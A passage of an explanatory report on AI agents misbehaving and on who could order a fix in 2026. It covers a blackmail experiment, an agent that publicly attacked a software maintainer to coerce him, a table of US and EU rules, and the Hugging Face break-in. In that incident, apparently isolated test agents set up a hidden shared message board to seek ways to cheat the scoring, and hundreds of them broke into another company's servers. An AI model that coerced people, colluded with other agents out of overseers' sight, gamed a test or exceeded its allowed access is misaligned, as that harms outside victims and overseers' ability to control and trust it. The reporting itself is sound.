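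The reply is right that one success can prove something is possible, as it can with a car. But this is a weaker finding for a language model, because a model can produce almost any text if someone steers it hard enough. The sceptics are therefore right to ask how often the behaviour occurs under realistic conditions. Their suggestion that the model was only playing a part is less reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues largely agree with it, but an agent with access to real email can still do harm while playing a villain.

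Sacks's claim about AI behaviour in the wild also needs qualifying. Lynch and colleagues cite a case in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was coercion outside a laboratory, though not blackmail over a shutdown.

### Who could order a fix in December 2026?

Most of the new AI rules require developers to publish or report information. Only the European Union's rules include a clear power to have a model withdrawn.

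| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What they ask of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, comply with demands to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
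| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. It can evaluate a model and, if it finds serious evidence of a large-scale risk, ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a risk, including one shown in a laboratory demonstration. However, the EU's AI Act concerns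 models on the European market, and it is less clear how far the Commission could act against a model that a company uses only internally.

California's law may well not require a company to report a laboratory demonstration. A model's deception of its developer is a critical incident only if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, so the blackmail experiment would not count. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. These limits keep the state from receiving too many reports about routine safety research, but they also mean that officials have to rely on what the company publishes to learn about such results.

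The New York law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own test results, but such a finding is different from an order to recall a product.

The White House accord has no legal force. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the month.

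### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a large test of the hacking skills of a released and an unreleased model. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a shared message board. They used it mainly to look for ways to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED, a California broadcaster, points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

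OpenAI said the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the codes that proved success, but expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the codes. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

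The break-in started in a test, but it was closer to a field incident than to a demonstration, because nobody staged it to prove a hazard and it had a victim outside the laboratory. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and three weeks later Alabama announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. Like an ordinary security patch, these measures make another escape less likely, but they do not remove the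 models' tendency to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether developers' planned remedies address the causes of such behaviour.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not depend on the definitions in its AI law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

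The state wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. More importantly, the state is asking for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices. Such an order could have some of the effects of a recall, but only after a court case that might take years.

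The break-in brought official action much faster than the blackmail study did, probably in part because it had a victim. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that officials respond only to real harm. The break-in happened a year later, when agents were more capable, and it involved a different company, which other states were already suing over its chatbot. Anthropic had also published its own findings and started working on a remedy, so officials had less to demand from it.

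Laboratory research may also have made the later legal action easier. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Its complaint cites OpenAI's own finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that publishes such research helps others prepare, but it also gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. METR had a similar worry when writing its report. OpenAI had invited METR's investigators in and could remove confidential material from what they published, and METR admits it was aware that its findings might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.
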